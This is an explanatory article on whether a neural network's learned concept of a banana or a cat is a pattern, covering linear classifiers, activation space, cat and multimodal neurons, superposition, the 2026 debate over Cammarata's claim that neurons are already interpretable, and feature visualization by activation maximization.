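# Whether a Neural Network's Learned Concept of a Banana or a Cat Is a Pattern

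## What a model's "concept of a banana" could mean

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "banana" or "cat". For more than a decade the best ones have been artificial neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers using labelled examples. A trained network can then label bananas in pictures it wasn't trained on, and people commonly say that it has learned the concept of a banana, or the pattern of one. They say similar things about language models, which are networks trained on text.

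"Pattern" and "concept" are both loose terms. "Pattern" could refer to something in the photographs, something in the file that holds the trained network, or something that happens inside the computer for a few milliseconds when it processes a photograph. "Concept" comes from psychology and philosophy, where its meaning is disputed. Telling the possible meanings apart requires some knowledge of how a network works, which a small classifier is enough to illustrate.

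### From a photograph to a score

In *Fruit recognition from images using deep learning*, Mureşan and Oltean (2017) built a fruit classifier. They stuck each fruit on the shaft of a slow motor, filmed it for twenty seconds in front of white paper as it turned, and cut the film into frames. By the end of 2018 they had 61,934 pictures under 90 labels. Three of the labels are for bananas: "Banana", "Banana Lady Finger" and "Banana Red". The plain "Banana" label has 490 pictures for training and 166 for testing.

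To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. Each of these pictures is 100 pixels by 100, with four numbers per pixel (hue, saturation, brightness and a grey level), so a banana enters the network as 40,000 numbers. A toy case from a Stanford course shows what happens next. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, take a picture of only four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. To get a score for "cat", the classifier multiplies each pixel by a number of its own, adds up the results and adds a constant:

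0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

The four multipliers are weights. Another four weights give the same pixels a "dog" score of 437.9, so this classifier would label the picture a dog. If the picture shows a cat, the weights are bad.

A neural network repeats this step many times. Each unit, or "neuron", computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and, in the fruit network as in many others, replaces a negative result with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Without zeroing or some other nonlinear step, the whole network would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, as Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Networks and Backpropagation*. A single weighted sum can separate two groups only if a straight boundary can be drawn between them.

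The fruit network begins with four convolutional layers. In the first, a filter of 100 weights covers a patch five pixels square and slides across the picture, producing a map of how strongly each patch matches it. The first layer has 16 filters and the fourth has 128. Two more layers follow, with 1,024 and 256 units, and each unit in them receives all the activations of the layer before. The network then outputs one score per label. In the published code, it has about seven million weights. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes how, in networks of this kind, early layers may come to work as edge detectors while later ones become sensitive to parts of objects.

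Training starts from random weights. The program takes a batch of 60 pictures, computes their scores, turns the scores into probabilities and measures the loss, a number that grows as the probability of the right label shrinks. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 3.2 for "cat", and 5.1 and −1.7 for two other labels. The probability of "cat" is then e^3.2 / (e^3.2 + e^5.1 + e^−1.7), about 0.13, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that, about 2.0. Backpropagation calculates, from the last layer back to the first, how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

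Mureşan and Oltean ran 75,000 of these steps, and accuracy passed 90% within the first thousand. The finished network labelled 97.04% of the test pictures correctly, though nobody had programmed in that bananas are yellow or curved. The test pictures have the same blank backgrounds as the training ones, so that figure is a poor guide to how well the network would recognise bananas in a shop.

### Activations as points in a space

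For each picture, the layer's 256 units produce 256 activations. This list of numbers is a vector, and the numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. (With two units, one could plot the points on paper.) Pictures that produce similar activations have points close together.

A direction in the space is also a list of 256 numbers, and the network's last step contains one for bananas. Write h for the activation vector, w for the 256 weights that lead to the "Banana" output and b for a constant. The score is

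s = w · h + b

where w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Geometrically, that sum is the length of w times the distance that h extends along w. So the banana score measures how far a picture's point lies in the banana direction.

Researchers can also look for directions that correspond to no output label, such as one for stripes or curvature, and compute a score in the same way. A single unit is the special case of a direction that runs along one axis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature more broadly, as any geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of some concept and also has a causal effect on it. The definition doesn't specify whether the structure is a straight direction or something curved.

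### Category, extension and concept

A category is a set of things grouped together, such as all bananas. Its extension is the things in it, whatever anyone thinks about them. In the collection of fruit pictures, the extension of "Banana" is 656 frames of film. It excludes red bananas because they have their own label, so a network that put a red banana under "Banana" would be marked wrong. Even a perfect test score would therefore show that the network had mastered a different grouping from the everyday one.

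As a working definition, a concept is whatever in a mind or a model lets it sort things into a category, make inferences about them and think about the category. Two different concepts can apply to the same things, at least for a while. A shopper who picks bananas by colour and another who picks them by shape will choose the same fruit until they come across a green banana.

Whether models have concepts at all is an open question, and definitions of "concept" differ. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, gives a sense common in cognitive science: concepts are mental representations, physical things in the thinker that refer to things in the world and can be recombined in deliberate thought. Anyone who thinks that birds fly is using a concept of birds and a concept of flying. Being able to sort things into categories is not enough to have a concept in this sense. Shea's example, in the Open Encyclopedia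 of Cognitive Science, is that English speakers hear a sharp difference between "r" and "l", but can do so without a representation of either sound that they could reason with. Barez and colleagues instead define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts, and allow that some concepts may have no natural description in human terms. A concept in Shea's sense is a representation, while in theirs it is closer to the thing represented, and the feature is its manifestation inside the network. Philosophical theories also disagree about what a thinker must be able to do to have any concept.

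### Four things people call a pattern

Someone who says that a network has learned the pattern of a banana may mean **a regularity in the training images**. Pictures of bananas tend to share a yellow colour, a curve and tapering ends, whether or not the network exists. Photographs also contain regularities that nobody would put in a description of bananas, such as the white background. Mureşan and Oltean removed another, the direction a fruit pointed, by flipping pictures at random during training. In another run they removed colour, and accuracy on the test pictures was 94.24%, against 97.01% with hue, saturation and brightness, so shape and shading were enough for most of the sorting. We can't tell from the full-colour network's accuracy which regularities its scores depend on.

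The word can also mean **a template**, a stored model that the program matches against each image. Slides from a computer vision course at the University of North Carolina quote a 1977 description of the method: "point to point correlation of a model pattern with the image pattern". This sense is almost literal in a classifier with one layer. For each label, the classifier has one weight for each number in the picture, so one can arrange a label's weights as a picture and look at them, as Shapiro and Krishna (2025) do in their lectures at the University of Washington. The weighted sum measures how well the image fits the template.

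Whole-image templates work poorly on real objects, which turn, bend and block one another from view. Comparing raw pixels is also unreliable. Li and colleagues show a portrait beside three altered copies, one partly covered, one tinted and one shifted by a single pixel, and all three are equally far from the original in pixel distance. A deep network's first filters are templates for small patches, and its later weights are templates for arrangements of earlier activations. Many of these templates are shared between labels. Like the rest of the weights, they remain stored when the machine is off. It is less clear whether together they form anything worth calling a template of a banana.

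The concept could also be **the activations that a banana image produces**. These exist only while the model runs, and a picture of a lemon produces different ones. Two photographs of bananas also produce different activations, so we can only talk about "the" banana pattern if we have a standard for when two sets of activations count as the same. Neuroscientists face this problem with brains, and Mace argues in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that it is unclear what measure they should use.

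Finally, "the pattern" may mean **the arrangement of weights** that makes banana images produce those activations. This arrangement does persist. Mureşan and Oltean's training program saves the weights to a file, which a separate program later loads to label a new photograph. In *The Appeal of PDP*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton (1986) stressed the difference between weights and activations. In parallel distributed processing (PDP) models, their name for neural-network models of the mind, "the patterns themselves are not stored"; the network keeps only the connection strengths that re-create them.

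One of their examples is a small network about two gangs, in which each member has a unit linked to units for that member's age, schooling, marital status and so on. Activating the unit for the gang called the Jets makes the units for "single", "in their 20s" and "junior high school" the most active of their kinds, although no one Jet has all the typical values. The network stores no separate description of the typical Jet, which appears as activations when someone probes for it. Similarly, the 256 weights that lead to the fruit network's "Banana" output are easy to find, but they do nothing useful without the millions that produce their inputs.

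### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from its content, what it represents. On a map, a blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. In the fruit network, an activation vector is a candidate vehicle, and being a banana is a candidate content.

Researchers who study the insides of networks often fail to distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from well-known papers in which "feature" sometimes means a part of the network, connected to other parts by weights, and sometimes means something in the picture, such as a dog's head. "Pattern" is ambiguous in the same way. Yellow, curved and tapering are properties a banana picture may have, so they belong to the content. The activations are the vehicle,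 and the weights are the lasting arrangement that produces them when a picture comes in. "The network has found the banana pattern" could refer to any of these, so evidence for one reading can be mistaken for evidence for another.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) also uses this distinction to separate the research question of what contents models represent from that of which parts of a model are the vehicles. Suppose one unit in the fruit network has a high activation for every banana picture and a low one for everything else. That unit is a candidate vehicle, but its content could be bananas, yellow curved things, or yellow curved things on white paper. Landau and Keren describe an old form of this problem, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in bad light sets off the same state as a dog, correlation alone gives no reason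 to say that the state represents dogs and misrepresents the horse. The state could equally represent dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light, in which case there is no mistake.

A state inside a network may also represent nothing, in any demanding sense. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, prefer the neutral term "internal state". They ask whether the state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals and in a format that later stages could use, and whether those stages do use it. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them much further before that information is easy to read off. In a network, a researcher might train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, and recover "banana" from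 a layer even though nothing later in the network depends on that information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the word "representation" for activations that carry information, that the network uses, and that can misrepresent.

The search for neurons that respond to cats, which became famous in 2012, tests whether the vehicle can be as small as one unit in a real network. Two other experiments concern content, because they test which properties of an image a network's score depends on. In one, researchers generated pictures from noise to raise a network's banana score. In the other, they made a network label a banana a toaster by placing a printed sticker beside it. Pictures of a cat with the skin of an elephant separate shape from texture, which normally go together.

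Work on zebras and stripes tests whether a property that people choose in advance has a direction in activation space, and whether the zebra score is sensitive to it. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, researchers found a direction in a language model without labelled examples and then strengthened it while the model ran, which tests whether the model uses it. Work on "animal", "mammal" and "cat" tests whether the directions for categories are related in the same way as the categories. Comparisons of how people and models sort the same objects test whether those that agree on which objects belong together also rely on the same properties.

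## Neurons that answer to cats

The simplest way for a network to have a concept of a cat would be to have a single neuron that activates strongly when a cat is in view and weakly otherwise. Neuroscientists call such a brain cell a "grandmother neuron", after an imagined cell that fires only when its owner sees their grandmother. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) asked whether an artificial network could learn such a neuron from unlabeled pictures. They reasoned that if it could, a baby might in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them.

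### The cat neuron of 2012

The team, from Stanford and Google, took one 200-by-200-pixel colour frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They trained a network with about a billion weights on these frames for three days, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

The pictures had no labels to compare the network's output with, so the network learned to reproduce its own input. It computed activations from a picture and rebuilt the picture from them, and the loss measured the difference between the two pictures. A second term in the loss penalised activity in groups of units, which favours describing each picture with few active groups and putting similar filters in the same group. A pooling unit then combined each group by taking the square root of the sum of its squared inputs. For example, inputs of 3 and 4 produce an output of 5 in either order. Pooling therefore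 makes a network less sensitive to small shifts and distortions. The full network stacked three stages of filtering, pooling and contrast adjustment.

The trained network's neurons weren't labeled, so the researchers needed labeled pictures to find one that responded to cats. They assembled 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures. For each neuron, they found the lowest and highest activation on this set, placed 20 evenly spaced thresholds in between, and counted how many pictures each threshold sorted correctly. They scored each neuron by the accuracy of its best threshold and took the neuron with the highest score as the cat neuron.

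| Method | Accuracy on cat faces |
|---|---|
| Answering "no cat" every time | 64.8% |
| Best neuron in the same network before training | 66.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 67.1% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as templates | 67.2% |
| K-means, a standard clustering method | 68.5% |
| Best neuron after training | 74.8% |

The cat neuron is famous, but its accuracy of 74.8% is modest. It gets about 7,200 of the 28,409 pictures wrong, while answering "no cat" every time would get 10,000 wrong.

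Choosing the best of many units on the same pictures used to measure its accuracy also inflates that accuracy, but luck can't explain much of the gap. The standard error on a test set of this size is about a quarter of a percentage point, so even the luckiest of a million equally good units would gain only a little over one point. The best neuron in the untrained network was selected the same way and reached only 66.0%, so training did produce a unit that responds to cat faces.

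A search for the best neuron can show that at least one neuron separates cat faces from other pictures to some degree. That would be true even if thousands of other neurons did nearly as well, or if a weighted sum of them did far better. The search can't establish the much stronger claim that the network represents cats by means of this neuron.

The neuron may also respond to something other than cats. The cat pictures came from one collection and the others from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, so a neuron sensitive to some difference between the two, such as close framing, might also have scored well. The researchers had a computer search for the image that activates the neuron most, and the result looked like a cat's face, which is some evidence that it does respond to cats. They ran a stricter control for their face neuron but reported none for cats. They removed every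 training picture in which a face detector found a face and trained the network again. The best neuron's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, below the best template's 74.0%, so the face neuron did depend on the network having seen faces.

### Deleting neurons

A correlation with cats also doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the neuron. Researchers can test this by holding the neuron's activation at zero and seeing what the network then gets wrong. Ari Morcos and three colleagues at DeepMind did this with several image classifiers in a 2018 paper, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*.

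They first gave each unit a score for class selectivity,

(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the unit's mean activation for the category that excites it most and b is its mean activation for all the other categories. A unit with a mean of 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. A unit active only for cats scores 1, and one equally active for everything scores 0. If a classifier relied on its cat neurons and dog neurons, deleting the most selective units should do the most damage. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity was a poor guide to the damage. Neurons that people could easily read were no more important than confusing ones. They also found that networks which had merely memorised their training pictures were more fragile under deletion than networks that could label new ones.

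Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single category. The standard ImageNet test has 1,000 categories with equal numbers of pictures, so a deletion that made the network mislabel every picture in one category would lower overall accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Bolei Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment later in 2018 and measured each category separately. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it is a good predictor of how much the unit matters to particular categories. Deleting a cat neuron may therefore harm the network's ability to label cats.

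A network may still not need such neurons. In 2020 Matthew Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that raised or lowered class selectivity during training. Lowering it improved one network's accuracy by over two percentage points. In another network, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and nearly to zero with a loss of about two points. Raising it reduced accuracy in every network they tried. A classifier can evidently label cats well with hardly any neurons devoted to single categories. But its neurons may be easy to describe. For example, a neuron for pointed ears would have low class selectivity because it would respond to cats, foxes and some dogs.

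### One neuron for a photo, a drawing and a written name

The networks in these experiments learned from pictures alone or from pictures with category labels. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. It has one network for images and another for text, and training adjusts both so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by Gabriel Goh and colleagues, describes a neuron in the image network that responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to images of the written word "spider". The network receives only pixels, so it processes the written word as an image. Goh and colleagues compared such neurons with a cell that neuroscientists had found in a patient's brain in 2005, which responded to photographs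 of the actor Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name.

No single visual template could match a spider, a man in a red suit and the printed word "spider". They share a subject, which makes this neuron a better candidate for a concept than the 2012 cat neuron, whose pictures all showed cats' faces. But such neurons don't match subjects exactly. The neuron that responds most strongly to Donald Trump also responds, more weakly, to political associates such as Mike Pence. The sensitivity to writing also causes errors. When Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A neuron like this may track things that tend to appear together in captioned pictures, which only partly match any category.

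### A neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars

Much of the argument about single neurons concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. It became the main network studied in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. Some of its neurons are easy to interpret. *Curve Detectors*, an article in the online journal Distill, describes early-layer neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. Images that activate them weakly, such as edges and angles, resemble curves, and if the neurons also respond to something unrelated, they must do so rarely.

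Neurons in later layers were harder to interpret. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues in the same journal, describes a neuron that activates strongly for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. When researchers looked at the images that activated this neuron most, including images they generated for the purpose, they found only cats and cars. If it were responding to a property that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, it should also have activated strongly for ferrets and snakes.

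Olah and colleagues also described how a neuron could come to respond to unrelated things. One layer of InceptionV1 has a car neuron, which gets its input from neurons for windows, wheels and car bodies. In the next layer, the car signal goes to several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. The network seemed to have a dedicated car neuron and then spread its information over neurons already used for something else, perhaps to save room.

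### Superposition with two neurons

The idea that a network saves room in this way is the superposition hypothesis. According to it, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as directions that overlap slightly. ("Feature" here means a property of the input.)

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that the network needs to record whether a picture contains a cat, a car or a banana. Give each property a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

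cat = (0.5, 0.87)
car = (0.5, −0.87)
banana = (−1, 0)

The activation vector for a picture is the sum of the directions for the things in it. The first number in each vector is the first neuron's activation, which is 0.5 for either a cat or a car. Anyone who studied only that neuron would find that it responds to both, like a small version of the cat-and-car neuron.

The next layer can still separate the three properties by measuring how far the vector extends along each direction, in the same way as the fruit network computes its banana score. For a picture of a cat, the results are:

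cat score = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 1
car score = 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ −0.5
banana score = 0.5 × (−1) + 0.87 × 0 = −0.5

The two scores of −0.5 are interference, which occurs because the directions overlap even though the vector contains only a cat. The value −0.5 is the cosine of 120 degrees, the angle between the directions. Most networks replace negative numbers with zero, which leaves the correct scores of 1, 0 and 0.

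A picture with both a cat and a car gives the vector (1, 0). Its scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after the negative score is set to zero, the cat and the car are each left at half strength. If the picture has all three properties, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and no information is left.

So the arrangement works well only when the properties are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each occurs independently in 1% of pictures, two or more of the three will occur together in about 0.03% of them. A network that gave one neuron to cats, one to cars and none to bananas would fail on the 1% of pictures that contain a banana. If each property has probability p, overlapping directions cause an error with probability 3p² − 2p³, and leaving one property out causes an error with probability p. Superposition therefore gives fewer errors whenever p is below one half.

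The saving grows with the number of neurons, because a space with hundreds of dimensions can hold a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a layer's capacity also depends on how later stages read it. If they read each feature with one weighted sum, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number of features active at once to recover every combination of active features. More complex decoding methods can work with a width roughly proportional to that number.

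A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. Without the banana, the directions could be (0.71, 0.71) for a cat and (0.71, −0.71) for a car. These are at right angles and don't interfere, but the first neuron still responds equally to cats and cars. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between directions. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists two other ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The network might represent a feature by something other than a straight direction, or it might combine inputs without having separate features.

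Because the hypothesis treats neurons as mixtures, it led researchers to look for the underlying directions instead. Their usual tool became the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that they could split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts.

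### The case that the evidence was misread

Nick Cammarata worked with Olah on *Zoom In* and helped persuade the field that neurons were tangled. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had both misread the evidence. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. The essay is about 26,000 words long and draws on several kinds of evidence.

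Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of an MIT Technology Review interview. This can be tested in the same way as the sleekness proposal. Other objects with a V of the right size should activate the neuron, and a cat seen from an angle that hides the V should not. If the proposal is right, the neuron is easier to interpret than Olah and colleagues thought, but it detects a shape rather than cats, and the network would have to represent the category "cat" somewhere else.

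Cammarata also rejects the account of the car signal that spreads into dog neurons. Superposition is useful only if something later in the network separates the mixed signals, as the three scores do in the example with two neurons. Cammarata reports that nothing later in InceptionV1 reads out that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This seriously weakens the original argument, which relied on a single circuit.

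The retraining experiments are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed readable. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding architectural improvements that others had since introduced to help deep layers learn. Cammarata judged 99–100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes remained readable. A neuron that covered many kinds of car in smaller versions split into neurons for specific kinds in larger ones. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), a summary of the essay, adds that layers with very few neurons also seemed to stay readable, and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

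This is a fair test of superposition, which predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated things in the same neuron. Cammarata found that the combined things were related. The measurement is the weak point, because Cammarata had the hypothesis and also judged which neurons were "easy to interpret". The original architecture also still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it. Cammarata thinks this is because its least readable neurons have expanded to cover neighbouring concepts.

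That growth is an example of what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history connects these responses, which could seem unrelated to someone who saw it only at the end of training. Because people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things, this kind of explanation is most convincing when, as here, someone has observed the neuron during training.

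### Neurons in language models

Most of the dispute now concerns language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. In these models, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the larger one. Earlier attempts to interpret these neurons had discouraging results. A 2023 Anthropic study scored the interpretability of neurons in a small model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

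Cammarata's preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B gives very different figures. A neuron's activation in this model can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign separately as a "pole". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have some unrelated jobs because the tool considered only the preceding text. A closer look showed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next.

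A technical companion followed on November 10, with Cammarata among its authors. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. They report three findings:

- When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.
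- Most neurons had either one mode, meaning one kind of computation that they take part in, or one mode that mattered far more than the rest.
- Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

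The last finding partly answers the worry about subjective judgement, because a vague or fanciful description wouldn't make good predictions. But distinguishing activating passages from random text is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token, and the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron. That figure applies to strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues say have most of the effect on the network's output. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, with more than one meaning.

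Researchers outside Goodfire have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found in January that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, so a neuron that looks polysemantic from what activates it can still have a single effect on the output. Across the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

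### Replies

An early critic, Chris Potts of Stanford University, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), another Newsroom America summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay makes the field look further along than it is. Potts's remark came before the companion paper, which has more measurements than the essay. Hilton's objection is harder to answer with measurements of this kind, because even a correct label for every neuron would not explain how the neurons together produce an answer.

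testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but regrets that nobody can tell whether the techniques apply to the leading laboratories' own models, whose architectures are not public.

The most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), examines the effect of scale. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, had to keep active per token to stay within the 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary, or "dense", models, larger models needed more neurons, but these were a smaller share of their total.

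| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the share still covered far more neurons. inneratom-ai also questions the 92.2% figure, which leaves out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the companion paper's rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together.

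inneratom-ai also checked the router's effect on selectivity. Neurons in the experts look very selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Part of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model.

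Individual neurons could still be readable, since a model could need 286,000 neurons for a token and each could have one clear function. But needing so many makes it less likely that reading neurons will make large models easy to follow. inneratom-ai will later test the 90% figure directly by labeling neurons independently.

Superposition may also occur in the residual stream, a running vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. This vector has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition there, where the need for compression is greatest, but thinks that having it in the neurons as well would create too much interference. If that is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons even though the two-neuron example describes something that happens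 elsewhere in the same model.

The best current evidence on how neurons work together comes from *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026). The study recorded which neurons mattered most for each of 10 million prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and looked for sets that repeatedly appeared together. One set has six neurons in six layers and makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Deleting all six changed the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average. Deleting the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, except four that are nearly always active, changed it by only 0.08.

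Deleting any one of the six did almost no damage. Other units can cover for a missing one, which may partly explain why DeepMind found so little difference in 2018 between deleting readable neurons and deleting confusing ones. It also means that even a rule about the word "an" depends on a group of neurons rather than a single one. Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the remaining prompts may involve groups their method missed, or computations that no small set of neurons carries out.

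## A banana drawn from noise, and a banana taken for a toaster

Le and colleagues needed thousands of cat pictures to find their cat neuron because neurons inside a network have no labels. A classifier's output for "banana" is already labeled, and its score depends only on the picture and the weights, so anyone with the weights can search for the picture that raises the score most. If the network has stored a template of a banana, one might expect this search to recover it.

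### Changing the picture instead of the weights

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), then at Google, described such a search. They began with an image of random noise and adjusted it little by little until banana shapes appeared. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had already written down an objective for searches of this kind. The program looks for the picture x that maximises

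S(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S(x) is the banana score, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Pixel values are relative to the average training picture, so a picture of zeros is the average one.

The program uses backpropagation, as in training, but this time to calculate how the score would change if each pixel rose slightly. The weights stay fixed. One step of the search is

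x ← x + η(∂S/∂x − 2λx)

where ∂S/∂x, the gradient, lists the effect of each pixel on the score and η is a small step size. Without the penalty, this is the plain update in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025).

For example, the cat score in the Stanford course's four-pixel classifier is a weighted sum, so its gradient is always the four cat weights, (0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0). With η = 1, λ = 0.01 and a starting picture of zeros, the first step gives (0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0), the second gives (0.396, −0.99, 0.198, 3.96), and the steps converge on (10, −25, 5, 100). These are the weights multiplied by 50, so the search produces the classifier's template. Without the penalty, the numbers would keep growing until they reached the limits of the pixel range.

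In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the program recalculates it at every step. The search ends at a local maximum, and a different starting picture may lead to a different maximum.

### How much of the drawing comes from the penalty

Mordvintsev and colleagues found that the search worked poorly by itself, but worked when they also required the picture to have statistics like those of natural images, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A common way to encourage this similarity is to penalise total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 10, 12 and 11 has a total variation of 3, while a row with the values 10, 200 and 15 has a total variation of 375.

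Without such a penalty, the search produces noise and fine, meaningless textures that the network responds to strongly. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in Distill, traces part of the problem to the way many networks shrink a picture between layers, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, stronger at some pixels than at their neighbours. The rest of the cause was still unclear.

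A recognisable drawing therefore depends on both the network and the penalty. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat the penalty as a hidden assumption about which pictures are likely, and point out that it introduces flaws of its own, such as excessive smoothness. But the total variation penalty is the same for "banana" and "toaster", so the information that gives only one drawing yellow curves has to come from the weights. This argument fails if the penalty comes from a second model trained on photographs, because that model may have learned what bananas look like.

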